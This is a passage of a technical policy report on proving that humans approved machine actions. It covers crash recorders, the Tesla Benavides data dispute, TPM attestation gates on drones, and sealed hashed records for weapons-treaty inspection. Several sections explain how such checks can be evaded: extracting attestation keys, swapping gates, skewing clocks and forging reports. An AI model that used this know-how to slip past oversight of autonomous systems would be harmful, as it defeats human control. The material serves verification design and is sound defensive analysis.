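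These gaps partly reflect what the recorder is for. *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* (Chen and Hynd, 2025) explains that in Great Britain such a record could establish that the company authorized to answer for the self-driving system, not the person in the car, was liable. But a UN working party agreed in 2022 that liability was a possible use of the data, not the main goal, according to meeting records on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules.

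Other gaps are there to protect privacy. The UN rules for ordinary crash recorders, published on EUR-Lex, exclude the date, time, location, vehicle number and any information about the driver. If national law requires it, data that investigators read from the automated-driving recorder together with the crash recorder must also omit dates and times, and give only the number of seconds between each event and the crash trigger. Investigators can then reconstruct the sequence of events but can't use those data alone to link it to a particular driver.

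A newer regulation, for cars that handle the whole driving task, would go further. It will count as adopted unless more than a fifth of the treaty's parties object within six months of 30 July 2026, according to a notice from the United Nations (2026). UN News (2026) reports that it also requires a recorder. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the group working on the recorder's contents agreed to require camera images from 7 seconds before a triggering event to 7 seconds after it, and has also discussed adding data from distraction and drowsiness warnings to ordinary crash recorders. Under draft guidance summarized in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, activation and deactivation data would be available on the car's own screen, so a driver could see them without the manufacturer's help.

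### The missing data in Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee's Tesla Model S ran through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida, at about 62 mph while he reached for a dropped phone. It hit a parked SUV and the couple standing beside it, killing Naibel Benavides Leon and severely injuring Dillon Angulo. McGee said he had been using Autopilot. Angulo and the Benavides family sued Tesla and asked for the "collision snapshot", data showing what the car's cameras had detected.

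Thadani and Siddiqui, in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash*, describe what happened to crash data that Tesla said it didn't have. The car uploaded the data snapshot to Tesla's servers moments after the crash and then marked its own copy for deletion, as Teslas routinely did. About two months later, a police investigator took the car's computers to a Tesla service centre, where a technician told him the data was corrupted. The technician later attested that he had never switched on the Autopilot computer, but Tesla withdrew that testimony after finding evidence against it.

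In 2024 the plaintiffs got the computers back from the police. Tesla suggested switching on the Autopilot computer to see what it held. The plaintiffs' outside expert, a hacker known as greentheonly, objected strongly because starting it could launch updates and destroy the evidence. The hacker worked from a forensic copy and within minutes found the key data and confirmation that Tesla had received the snapshot. Tesla later said in court that the data had been on its servers all along, which is hard to reconcile with testimony from a member of its Autopilot team that somebody at Tesla had probably deleted the server copy.

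A video that the hacker made from the data shows the car detecting a vehicle about 170 feet away and a pedestrian about 116 feet away. At 62 mph, a car covers those distances in about 1.9 and 1.3 seconds. The plaintiffs used the data to argue that the car should have warned McGee that the road was ending, and Tesla used it to argue that he could have reacted in time if he had been watching the road.

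Tesla's lawyer, Joel Smith, called the company's handling of the data "clumsy" but denied any impropriety. He told the jury that Tesla would never have thought of hiding data that helped its case. Judge Beth Bloom did not find sufficient evidence that Tesla had intentionally withheld the data, but she ordered the company to repay what the plaintiffs had spent retrieving it.

In August 2025 the jury found Tesla 33 percent responsible and awarded $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. Tesla asked Bloom to overturn the verdict, arguing that the evidence about the missing data was "highly prejudicial but irrelevant" (Condon, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*, 2025). She refused (Claims Journal, *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash*, 2026). Tesla's appeal is pending before the Eleventh Circuit (U.S. Chamber of Commerce,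 *Benavides v. Tesla Inc*, 2026). On 9 July 2026 the Chamber filed a brief supporting Tesla, as did the attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia (Electrek, *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*).

The case doesn't show that Tesla hid anything, but for about five years the people it had injured couldn't tell whether it was hiding the evidence or being careless with it, and they would have lost the evidence either way. They recovered it only because the police had kept the computers and an outsider knew how to read them. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened its controls, and that no one could now extract such data from a new crash. The victims of a new crash would therefore need a legal right to the data and a copy that the manufacturer can't delete.

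### The ethical black box

Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed a more general recorder in *The Case for an Ethical Black Box* (2017). They argued that every robot and autonomous system should continuously record its sensor data and relevant internal states, so that investigators could find out how and why it caused an accident. Suppose a care robot fails to call for help when someone falls. Footage from its camera would show the fall, but only the record of its internal states could show whether the software missed the fall or detected it and decided not to call.

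*An Ethical Black Box for Social Robots* (Winfield, Jirotka and two colleagues, 2022) is a draft specification for a device or software module that securely records a robot's sensor data, its movements and its control software's decisions. A common format would let an investigator read records from different manufacturers' robots.

An ethical black box on a drone could show that the software had ranked track 7 above track 9 before the operator saw either. It would be much less useful for showing what the operator did with that ranking, because it records what the machine does, so evidence of approval also requires a recorder at the console.

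### Custody and the operator's privacy

Tesla's car could have sent an encrypted copy of the snapshot to an outside custodian when it sent one to Tesla. A firm could do this with every recorded approval. Suppose the firm, the custodian and an official investigator each hold one share of the decryption key, and any two shares open the recording. Then the firm can't block an inquiry, and neither the custodian nor the investigator can browse recordings alone. The custodian can preserve only what the recorder sends, so this works best with a rule like the one in Regulation 157 that stops the machine when the recorder fails. Few armies would hand over targeting video even in encrypted form, so for weapons the custodian may have to hold only a hash, as in Gubrud and Altmann's scheme.

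Recording also puts the approver under surveillance. A manager who sees that one operator takes 40 seconds over each approval and another takes 9 may press the first to hurry, which would weaken the judgment the recorder is meant to document. Rules modeled on aviation's limits on cockpit audio could keep the recordings sealed until an inquiry opens, ban their use in staff appraisals, and set a date for deleting undisputed ones. The log can identify the approver as "operator 12" while a separate office keeps the list of names.

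Recording can also protect operators. A sealed recording of the screens at Bybit would have been the executives' best defence against suspicion of theft.

### What to capture for each approval

The storage figures below are rough estimates. They assume screen video at 2 megabits per second.

| What to capture | What a verifier can infer | Storage | Secrecy | Surveillance of the operator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
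| Display: video taken from the cable to the screen, starting a minute before the approval | This image and text were in front of the operator | 15 megabytes a minute | High, since it reveals the quality of the sensors or customers' data | Medium, since it shows all the operator's work on that screen |
| Alternatives: the options offered, their order and any preselected choice | The operator could have refused or chosen another target, and the software did or didn't favour one option | A few kilobytes | High for weapons, since it reveals how the software ranks targets | Low |
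| Time spent: when the request appeared and when the approval arrived | The operator had at most this long to consider the request | A few bytes | Low | Medium, since managers can rank operators by speed |
| Inputs: clicks, keystrokes, zooming and cancelled choices | Somebody examined the image or changed a selection, for unknown reasons | A few kilobytes | Low | High |
| Identity: the key's identifier and the signature, perhaps with a photograph | This key signed, and the person in the photograph was probably at the console | About 100 bytes, or 100 kilobytes with a photograph | High, since an enemy could target named operators | High with a photograph |
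| Command: the exact bytes that the operator signed | The key authorized this action | About 500 bytes | High, since it reveals targets and methods | Low |
| Result: the machine's own report and any sensor video | The machine did or didn't keep to the command, if its report is accurate | From a few bytes to tens of megabytes | High | Low |

Video takes up almost all the storage. Recording one screen for an eight-hour shift takes about 7 gigabytes, while everything else in the table except the photograph and the sensor video fits in a few kilobytes per approval. A firm whose staff approve emails could avoid most of this storage by keeping the text of each request and a single still image of the screen. But a strike operator watches live video, and a still image would leave out the bus that drove into view two seconds before the release.

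## Using hardware attestation to show that the approval was required

A signed order and a video of the operator's screen can show that a person approved a missile's release at 14:02. But if the drone's software would have fired at 14:03 anyway, the order made no difference, and the next strike might go ahead without one. To show that the drone could not have fired alone, the air force needs a gate, a component that allows an action only after checking that it has a valid approval. It also needs a way to convince outsiders that the gate works.

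### The gate

On the drone, the gate could be a small computer between the flight software and the circuit that releases the missile. When an order arrives, the gate checks the operator's signature against a stored list of public keys. It then checks the order's device, one-time number and expiry. If every check succeeds, it closes the circuit once. The targeting software has no other way to release the missile. Zhao proposes that the mail gateway check for a grant before delivering an email, which would make the gateway a gate too.

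*Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) Architecture* (Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues, RFC 9334), the IETF's reference document on attestation, suggests a related use in power grids and chemical plants, where dangerous equipment would accept commands only from devices that have proved their condition. For the drone, the console would prove its condition to the gate. Convincing a rival state requires the gate to prove its own condition to an outsider. A careful designer would do both, because even a sound gate would accept orders that a hacked console had tricked an operator into signing.

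### How a device reports its software

Remote attestation lets a verifier check a device's software from a distance. Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, in *Remote Integrity Verification of Network Devices Containing Trusted Platform Modules*, set out the procedure for routers and similar equipment. It uses a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a standard type of security chip. On the drone's gate, it would work like this:

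1. During manufacture, the chip generates a key pair and keeps the secret key. The manufacturer signs a certificate that links the public key to the device's serial number.
2. At start-up, a fixed piece of code hashes the first program before running it. This hash is called a measurement. Each program then measures the next one before starting it.
3. The chip adds each measurement to a register by computing *new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)*. Software can't write to the register directly, and only a restart clears it. The device also lists the measurements in a log.
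4. The verifier sends a new random number.
5. The chip signs the register's value together with that number. The device sends this signed report and the log.
6. The verifier checks the signature, the certificate and the number, and recomputes the register from the log. It then compares the measurements with reference values, which are the hashes of the approved programs.

Some parts of the device, called roots of trust, have to be trusted without being measured. They include the chip that protects the key and the register, and the fixed code that makes the first measurement. If that code reports a false measurement, none of the later measurements are reliable.

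RFC 9334 gives names to the parties involved.

| Role in RFC 9334 | Task | On the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Attester | Produces the evidence | The gate with its security chip |
| Endorser | Vouches that the device can measure and sign reliably | The chip's manufacturer |
| Reference Value Provider | Supplies the expected hashes | Whoever compiled the approved programs |
| Verifier | Checks the evidence | The treaty body |
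| Relying Party | Acts on the result | The rival state |

For network equipment, the manufacturer usually acts as both Endorser and Reference Value Provider. A rival state would probably reject this for a weapon, because the manufacturer works for the air force. The treaty body could instead compile the programs and compute the reference values itself.

Separating the Verifier from the Relying Party helps protect secrets. The evidence reveals which software versions the gate runs, and an enemy could use that to look for known weaknesses. In what Birkholz and colleagues call the passport model, the device sends its evidence to the Verifier, gets back a signed result, and shows others only that result. The rival state would then learn that the drone had passed but not which versions it was running.

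### An example with two programs

Suppose the gate runs a loader, then an approval program that checks the orders. The hashes below are invented and shortened, and the register starts at 0000.

| Step | Approved software | Approval program changed |
|---|---|---|
| Measurement of the loader | 8c2e | 8c2e |
| Register after the loader | H(0000 ‖ 8c2e) = 5b90 | H(0000 ‖ 8c2e) = 5b90 |
| Measurement of the approval program | 41d7 | c0f5 |
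| Register after the approval program | H(5b90 ‖ 41d7) = e36a | H(5b90 ‖ c0f5) = 27b1 |

In the last column, the air force has removed the signature check from the approval program. The loader measures the changed program before running it, so the chip signs 27b1 instead of e36a. The changed program could write 41d7 in the log, but the verifier would then compute e36a from the log and find that it doesn't match the signed 27b1. The program could also add more measurements to the register, but, as with a hash chain, it has no practical way to get back to e36a.

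If the air force changed the loader so that it always reported 41d7, the loader's own measurement would no longer be 8c2e, because the fixed code measures the loader first.

The order of the measurements also affects the result. An ordinary operating system may start its programs in a different order each time, so there may be no single correct value, and the verifier has to check each log entry. If the gate always runs the same two programs in the same order, the verifier only has to check that the result is e36a.

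The measurements must cover settings as well as programs. If the crew can switch off the "approval required" setting, the approval program has the same hash whether the setting is on or off. The measurements must also cover the list of operators' public keys, because an air force could add a server's key to the list and have the server sign every order. Fedorkow and colleagues include configuration and credentials among the things a device can measure.

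### What a correct report leaves open

When the treaty body receives a valid report containing e36a, it can conclude that a device with this chip loaded the approved programs when it last started, but not yet that the drone needed an order to fire.

A hash only identifies a program, so the approved program may still have a bug that makes it accept a blank signature. Inspectors have to read the source code and check that the compiled program matches it, which is a good reason to keep the gate small and separate from the targeting software. An air force might let inspectors read a short program that checks signatures, even if it would never show them how the drone recognizes a tank.

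The program may also be compromised after it starts. If the gate starts at 09:00 and an attacker exploits a bug in it at 13:00, the register still contains e36a at 14:02. Fedorkow and colleagues exclude continuous checking of running software from their procedure. The verifier's random number shows that the chip signed the report recently, but the measurements in the report may be hours old.

A drone could also pass the check before take-off and then restart with different software. Reports under the current TPM standard include a count of restarts, so the treaty body could compare the counts from before take-off and after landing. If they match, the gate probably ran the same software throughout the flight.

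A gate that runs perfectly may still not control the missile. Measuring software can't reveal a second wire from the flight computer to the release circuit, so inspectors would have to trace the wiring and seal it. The gate also may not be on the drone. Fedorkow and colleagues warn that a thief who moved a genuine TPM into a counterfeit device might make that device indistinguishable from a real one. An air force already has the chip, and could leave the whole gate in a hangar to answer the treaty body's challenges while the drone flew with another computer.

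Internet services have a similar problem. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports on research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar at TU Dresden, which found that a user's software could verify a genuine server and still send its data to a compromised machine. The researchers tested seven ways of tying the attestation report to the connection, and none prevented this. The weakness affected the system that Meta uses to process WhatsApp data privately.

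The evidence would be stronger if it were linked to each strike. A TPM can hold a signing key that works only while the register contains the approved value. If the gate used that key to sign a receipt for every order, each receipt would be evidence that the approved program had processed that order. It still wouldn't show that the missile's launch command had passed through the gate, or that the air force had no undeclared drones without gates.

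### The attacks of 2025

All this evidence depends on the key staying secret. In 2025, researchers published three attacks on the trusted execution environments (TEEs) of server processors. A TEE is a protected area that hides a program's data from whoever runs the machine and can sign a report on the code it ran. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) explains that a TEE lets one company run the chip while another secures it. Intel's TEEs are SGX and TDX, and AMD's is SEV-SNP.

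| Attack | Result | Cost of equipment | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battering RAM | Gave access to protected data on Intel and AMD servers | Under 50 euros | Intel and AMD consider physical attacks out of scope |
| WireTap | Extracted the key that signs SGX attestation reports | About $1,000 | Intel considers it out of scope |
| TEE.fail | Extracted attestation keys from newer Intel servers and a signing key from protected software on an AMD server | Under $1,000 | Intel considers it out of scope. AMD plans no fix |

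The Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail attacks all require physical access to the machine. Researchers at KU Leuven in Belgium developed Battering RAM with British colleagues. According to the university, someone with physical access could carry out the attack without leaving a trace. Researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University developed WireTap and then TEE.fail. The Hacker News (2025) gives the cost of WireTap. In *TEE.fail* (2026), Chuang, Seto and colleagues note that earlier work had put the cost of equipment for this kind of attack at around $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts.

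A stolen attestation key is worse for a verifier than stolen data, because its holder can put a valid signature on a report containing e36a for a machine that has no gate. Chuang and colleagues took keys from Intel machines whose status was fully trusted and up to date, and used them to forge reports. They also passed Nvidia's attestation for AI chips while running the work without any protection.

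Intel responded in *TEE.fail* (2025) that the research doesn't change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for not planning a fix. Intel also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not fix the weakness in existing processors with an update.

Newer technology has not solved the problem. Intel plans to replace SGX with TDX, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*, but TEE.fail also worked on TDX. In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) announced another cheap physical attack that can forge TDX reports. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes an attack that needs only software, not physical access, to forge valid reports on AMD's SEV-SNP.

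These attacks targeted server processors, so they don't prove that a separate security chip on a drone would fail. But they are a good reason to doubt any claim that extracting a key would cost an owner too much.

### When the owner has the machine

The chipmakers' position makes more sense for their usual customers. According to the primer *AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), AMD's design assumes that whoever physically hosts the machine won't attack the hardware. A cloud company that rents out servers has little reason to attack them and would lose customers if anyone found out.

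*Attestable Audit* (2026) therefore recommends running attested services on machines that belong to a third party with no incentive to cheat, such as a cloud company. A firm could run its mail gateway on a cloud company's servers, for example, where its own staff couldn't touch the hardware. Attestation alone can't show who holds a machine, so *TEE Anchor* (2026) proposes that the organization holding it also vouch for it. According to Chuang and colleagues, some blockchain services that rely on TEEs have begun checking where processors are or accepting only listed ones.

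An air force can't do the same with a drone. It keeps the drone in its own hangars for years, can practise attacks on identical spare parts, and may have help from a government laboratory. The treaty body could accept only the keys of individually listed gates, which would make a key from another chip useless, but the air force has the listed gates too.

Permissive action links, the locks on US nuclear weapons, are a less helpful precedent for a treaty gate than they seem, because a treaty gate has to restrain its own owner. The United States owned the weapons and wanted the locks to work, since they protected it against whoever was holding the weapons.

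The choice of chipmaker causes further distrust. If a company in the air force's own country makes the chip, the company could certify a key that isn't in any gate, and the air force could use that key to sign false reports. If the rival state makes it, the air force may worry that a hidden function will block missile releases during a war. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, point out that people have suspected the US National Security Agency of deliberately weakening two encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. Hidden weaknesses could be even harder to find in a chip's physical defences. Recorders with an open design that inspectors install themselves would avoid some of this distrust.

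### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes hardware meant to resist tampering even by a state that owns it. Each AI chip would sit in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called a guarantee processor, which monitors the data going in and out and signs claims about the AI chip's work. If somebody tries to open the enclosure, the device erases its secret keys and could also destroy the AI chip.

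The devices are mainly meant to let states check how others train and use AI in data centres. Aarne and Petrie suggest that states might also use them to prove that their drones require a human in the loop, but they call using such devices in military systems "still quite speculative".

Rival states would have to agree on the design of the devices before they could trust them. Aarne and Petrie suggest reviewing an existing design together or creating a new one. Another option is to put two guarantee processors in each device, one from each bloc, and have the device lock if their outputs differ. A bloc's hidden backdoor would then be useless unless the other bloc's chip had it too. Each bloc could also build the enclosures for the other's chips, since it would want them to be hard to open. Having each bloc build the other's guarantee processors wouldn't work, because a bloc could build in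 a flaw that let it restrict the other's chips.

The states would also have to watch production. Aarne and Petrie's measures include cameras and staff from each bloc in the factories, independent testing of every guarantee processor, and a detailed examination of perhaps one finished device in 1,000. If an attacker slipped 1,000 compromised devices into production, the chance of examining at least one would be 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 percent. That may be enough to deter cheating in large data centres, but an air force might need only 40 compromised gates, which would lower the chance to about 4 percent. To have a 95 percent chance of catching one, inspectors would have to examine about 7 percent of all the gates and recognize every compromised gate they examined.

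Devices that only report are weaker than devices that enforce a rule, because the owner can stop the reports and break the commitment at any time. Aarne and Petrie think reporting could still work if both sides want proof and each can respond in kind when the other stops. A device that enforces a rule is closer to a gate, but a chip must be able to check the rule. Aarne and Petrie note that a chip would have difficulty detecting whether it was controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone was dropping packages or bombs. The check is much easier for a missile gate, which only has to check a signed order.

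Enforcement could also give a rival too much power. In the design by Petrie and colleagues, a device may block its chip unless the owner installs regular updates, perhaps every three months. States could choose to give a group of governments control over the rules. An air force would probably refuse any arrangement that let an enemy disable its drones by delaying an update.

Even a perfect device could be replaced. Petrie and colleagues call it "a very difficult problem" to ensure and verify that nobody can swap the chip in a conflict. The enclosure protects its contents, but technicians could remove the whole unit and install an unrestricted one from storage. Building the gate into the missile's firing circuit would make this slower, but other states would then need to check that it was properly built in. Aarne and Petrie leave open how those states could do that without learning too much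 about the weapon.

An air force would have a strong reason to make the swap if the enemy jammed its radio links, because a drone that needs an order can't fire when no order gets through. The replacement unit couldn't sign valid receipts, so inspectors could discover the swap afterwards if the government let them back in and they could establish which missiles the drone had fired.

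## Letting a rival state check sealed records of weapon use

Inspectors can match missiles with orders after a war only if somebody recorded each shot when it happened. The government that fired the missiles has those recordings and won't show them to an enemy during the fighting. Gubrud and Altmann therefore propose that the government keep the recordings and give the treaty body only their hashes. Altmann, who restated the scheme in 2024, rejects live monitoring of the battlefield because it could impede operations and give enemies useful information.

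The state's record of an attack starts just before the operator selects the target and ends shortly after the command to fire. It contains the video and other data on the operator's screen, a camera view of the console with the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes that identify the operator and the responsible commander. The codes could be stored in physical keys that the weapon needs in order to work.

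Each console also has a "glass box", which stores the hash of this record and the time of the command. It is called a glass box because its hardware and software are open to inspection. Gubrud and Altmann call the hash and the time together a "use of force identifier". A second glass box, on the weapon, detects the shot. It stores the time and a hash of the weapon's own data, and receives the console's identifier over the radio link. States would register every remotely operated weapon with the treaty body. Its inspectors would visit periodically to copy the identifiers and check that the boxes work and are installed correctly.

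### One strike, from command to inspection

Suppose operator 12 fires at track 7 from drone 0417 on 12 May 2026. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

| Time | Event | Console's glass box | Drone's glass box |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14:01:17 | The record begins | | |
| 14:02:09 | Operator 12 selects track 7 | | |
| 14:02:17.0 | Operator 12 gives the command to fire | Stores 14:02:17.0 | |
| 14:02:18.4 | The missile leaves the drone | | Stores 14:02:18.4 |
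| 14:02:20 | The record ends | Stores its hash, c41e | |
| 14:02:21 | The console's box sends its identifier | | Stores c41e and 14:02:17.0 |
| 14:02:25 | The drone finishes recording its own data | | Stores their hash, 7b09 |

In December the treaty body asks for the record for hash c41e. The air force hands over the file, and an inspector computes its hash. If the result is c41e, nobody has altered the file since the console's box hashed it in May. The inspector checks the drone's data against 7b09 in the same way, and can then watch the video to see whether a hand pressed the release control when the command appears in the data.

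The inspector also compares the two times and finds that the command came 1.4 seconds before the launch. It had to come first if it caused the launch. The identifier c41e in the drone's box shows that this drone was in contact with this console at about the time of the strike. It is weaker evidence that the drone waited for the command, because the console sends the identifier after the launch.

### When the clocks disagree

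If each clock may be wrong by up to *e* seconds, the measured gap between command and launch may be wrong by up to 2*e*. The inspector can be sure that the command came first only if the measured gap is larger than 2*e*. With clocks accurate to a tenth of a second, the true gap in the example is between 1.2 and 1.6 seconds. With clocks accurate to one second, it is between −0.6 and 3.4 seconds, so the drone may have fired before the command.

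Gubrud and Altmann don't say how accurate the clocks must be. A quartz clock that drifts by one part in a million gains or loses 2.6 seconds in 30 days, more than the gap in the example. Satellite signals can correct the drift, but armies routinely jam them.

A clock error can hurt an honest air force or help a dishonest one. If the drone's clock is two seconds slow, its box stamps the launch 14:02:16.4, before the operator's command, and a lawful strike looks autonomous. Now suppose the drone fires by itself at 14:02:15, and the operator sees the launch and presses the control at 14:02:17. If the drone's clock is three seconds fast, its box stamps the launch 14:02:18, after the command, and the strike passes inspection. A margin for error would not solve this. If the treaty accepted launches stamped up to two seconds before the command, an operator could approve a strike two seconds after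 the drone had fired, and the strike would still pass.

A designer can avoid the problem by timing both events on one clock. Before the launch, the console could send the drone's box a hash of the signed order. The drone's box would then log the hash's arrival at 14:02:17.5 and the launch at 14:02:18.4. Even if its clock were an hour wrong, the log would show that the hash arrived 0.9 seconds before the launch.

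### What a hash gives away

The 63-second video in the example takes up about 16 megabytes at 2 megabits per second, and its SHA-256 hash takes up 32 bytes. To test a guess about the video against a stolen hash, an enemy would have to reproduce all 16 megabytes exactly, including the random noise from the camera's sensor, which even someone who had stood next to the target couldn't do.

A short record, as with a signed order, needs random data added before it is hashed, or an enemy could work out its contents by guessing. Suppose a separate hash covers only the target's coordinates, and the enemy knows that the strike was in a valley 10 kilometres long and 10 kilometres wide. The valley has 100 million possible positions to the nearest metre, and an ordinary computer can hash them all within minutes and find the match. The state must therefore add a random number to the coordinates before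 hashing them, and keep that number secret until it discloses the coordinates.

Gubrud and Altmann expect a state to reveal only selected details of a strike, so the scheme needs short records that can be checked separately. If the whole file has a single hash, an inspector needs every byte to check any part of it. To show an inspector the operator's hands without revealing how sharp the drone's camera is, the air force must hash the parts separately and combine the hashes in a Merkle tree.

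Perry (2025), in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads*, describes a system that does this, designed with Daniil Zhukov. US-Russian treaties have limited missiles and bombers but have never tracked individual warheads, partly because both countries consider that information too sensitive. In this system, whenever a country moves, repairs or dismantles a warhead, it sends the other country a hash that covers the time, the place, the operation, the staff responsible and several other fields. The system hides field *j* of update *i* as

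*hᵢⱼ = H(σᵢⱼ ‖ xᵢⱼ)*, with *σᵢⱼ = PRF(k, (i, j))*

Here *x* is the content of the field, and *PRF* is a function whose results look random to anyone who doesn't have the secret key *k*. The country can recompute every *σ* from *k*, so it doesn't have to store millions of random numbers. But a thief who got *k* could start guessing the contents of every field.

The updates for each warhead form a hash chain. At agreed intervals, each country picks some of the other's updates and asks to see particular fields in them. In one of Perry's examples, Russia learns that an update concerned maintenance in Texas and that an earlier update concerned the same warhead, but not which warhead it was.

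Each update also comes with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the hidden data obey the treaty's rules and reveals nothing else about them. A proof might show, for example, that a hidden command time was earlier than a hidden launch time. In tests of the prototype, preparing a proof took about 37 minutes and checking it took about 0.02 seconds. Preparing a proof before a strike would take far too long, but an air force could do it the same evening.

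The two countries don't trust each other's hash functions, so the system applies both the American SHA-256 and a Russian standard, GOST R 34.11-94, and joins the results. Anyone swapping a record would have to defeat both functions at once. Joining the hashes doesn't protect secrecy in the same way, because if either function had a hidden flaw that exposed its input, the joined hash would expose that input too.

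The treaty body's database also contains a time stamp in each identifier, so a thief would find more than the "strings of gibberish" that Gubrud and Altmann describe. If the thief could also tell which station had sent each identifier, forty from one station within an hour would reveal an attack under way. The glass box could hash the time with random data as well, and the state could reveal it only for the strikes that inspectors select. The number of strikes would still be visible.

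### Delaying disclosure

Altmann proposes that the treaty body wait until a record no longer matters to the fighting, which could take months but probably not much more than a year. By then the positions in the video are out of date. The camera's quality may stay secret for much longer, which is one more reason to hash the parts separately. *Novel Authentication of Monitoring Data* (2014) describes the Red Box, an arms control device then under development that would let the inspected state review sensor data and redact some of it while the other side could still trust the rest.

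The delay means the scheme can't stop a violation in progress. An autonomous strike in May might not be discovered until the following spring, when the war could be over. Also, until the inspectors' next visit, the only copies of the identifiers are on the air force's own equipment.

Altmann mentions an alternative in which control stations pass their identifiers to a national server and the treaty body downloads them over a secure channel. With daily downloads, the air force would have a day to tamper with the boxes instead of months. But the treaty body would learn about the pace of the fighting almost as it happened, and so would any spy on its staff. A state that distrusts the treaty body might therefore prefer monthly visits.

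### A device that both sides can trust

A glass box would sit in an air force's control station and report to a body that the air force's rivals help to run. Each side might suspect the other of using it to cheat. The United States and the Soviet Union had the same problem in the 1970s, when experts proposed that each country bury seismometers in the other's territory to detect nuclear tests.

Adleman and Rivest (1978) explain the conflict in *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design*. The United States had to make sure that the Soviet Union couldn't replace the signals of an explosion with those of quiet ground. Encrypting the transmissions would prevent this, but then the Soviet Union couldn't tell whether the device was also sending out secrets. One proposal was to give the Soviet Union each month's key at the end of the month, so that it could read that month's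 transmissions. Apparently a month was too long to wait, and changing the keys more often would have made them too hard to manage. Altmann's scheme uses delay to protect secrets, but here a delay would have endangered them, because the Soviet Union would have discovered a leak only after the information had left.

A key pair solved the problem. The seismometer held the secret key, and the Soviet Union got the matching public key, which let it read every transmission but not forge one. Adleman and Rivest thought the idea might have come from Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia National Laboratories, which develops American nuclear weapons. Diffie writes in *Ten Years of Public-Key Cryptography* that the host country also wanted to be sure the instruments measured only the size of an explosion and not details of the weapon's design.

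The United States had made the key pair, so it could still have signed a fake recording of a Soviet test without a neutral country being able to tell. Simmons (1988) removed this weakness in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* by combining two or more authentication channels, so that each party had to trust only the part it had contributed. A forgery would go undetected only if all the parties colluded, so an outside arbiter could accept the data. A glass box could copy this with two signing chips, one from the air force and one from the treaty body. Requiring both signatures for a valid identifier would prevent the air force from replacing identifiers and the treaty body from inventing strikes.

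Simmons assumed that the sensor was sound and that the parties could cheat only by manipulating its data. That was reasonable for a seismometer in the ground, but it is a bigger assumption for a glass box, because the air force controls everything in view of the box's camera.

The sensors that monitor the world for nuclear tests use signatures of this kind. *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) recommended public-key methods for all critical stations, since many countries would need to check the data. Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes the resulting system. Each station signs its data with ECDSA, using a key generated inside a security token. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building with a switch that reports any intrusion. If a signature fails verification,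 the international data centre doesn't use the data to look for explosions. Commands to the stations, such as an order to recalibrate, also need signatures. Running the system takes trained staff, and in 2023 the CTBTO, the organization that runs the network, offered station operators an online course in generating keys and installing certificates.

Analysts also compare each station's signals with those from the rest of the network, a safeguard that would be hard to copy for drones. If a country faked one station's data to hide an explosion, stations in other countries would still detect it. The air force owns both the console and the drone that carry the glass boxes, so agreement between the boxes is much weaker evidence.

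Fujimoto and Benz (2026) point out in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* that past arms control treaties relied on physical measurements that experts on both sides could check. For example, inspectors measured neutrons to distinguish the banned Soviet SS-20 missile from the permitted SS-25, which looked the same from outside. But no instrument can measure whether a person chose a target.

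A more recent Sandia sensor design, for door switches, cameras and similar monitors, has two features that would suit a glass box (Sandia National Laboratories, 2019). The device numbers every message, and its enclosure destroys the secret key if somebody tampers with it. If inspectors found records 211 and 213 in a glass box but not 212, they would know that one was missing.

### How many records to check

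In 2013, Gubrud and Altmann wanted the treaty body to request a record only when it had enough evidence to suspect an autonomous attack. Altmann's later version also allows random selection. If a share *f* of the records are false, inspectors recognize a false record with probability *q*, and they check *n* records at random from a much larger number, the chance of finding at least one false record is

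*P = 1 − (1 − fq)ⁿ*

If 2 percent of attack records are false and inspectors recognize every false record they see, checking 100 records at random gives them an 87 percent chance (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰) of finding at least one false record.

| False records | Chance of recognizing one | Records checked | Chance of finding at least one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100% | 100 | 87% |
| 2% | 100% | 149 | 95% |
| 2% | 50% | 100 | 63% |
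| 2% | 10% | 100 | 18% |
| 0.2% | 100% | 100 | 18% |

The chance of discovery depends as much on whether inspectors recognize false records as on how many there are. An air force can cut that chance from 87 to 18 percent by cheating a tenth as often, or by cheating at the same rate but making its false records so convincing that inspectors recognize only one in ten. The 87 percent figure is therefore best read as an upper limit for 100 checks at the original rate of cheating.

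Random checks will probably miss a single false record, so Altmann would also let states challenge particular strikes. The government whose soldiers died in the vehicle knows roughly when and where the strike happened, and the treaty body can look for an identifier with a matching time. If there isn't one, the air force may have left the attack out of its records.

The treaty body must choose the records after it has received the hashes, since an air force that knew the choice in advance could follow the rules for those strikes alone. The air force may suspect the treaty body of picking the videos that the air force's rivals most want to see. Each side could therefore choose a secret random number and send the other a hash of it. They would then reveal both numbers and use the sum to select the records, so neither could steer the choice. The treaty should also penalize a missing record, as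 it would a lost order log.

### Ways to defeat the scheme

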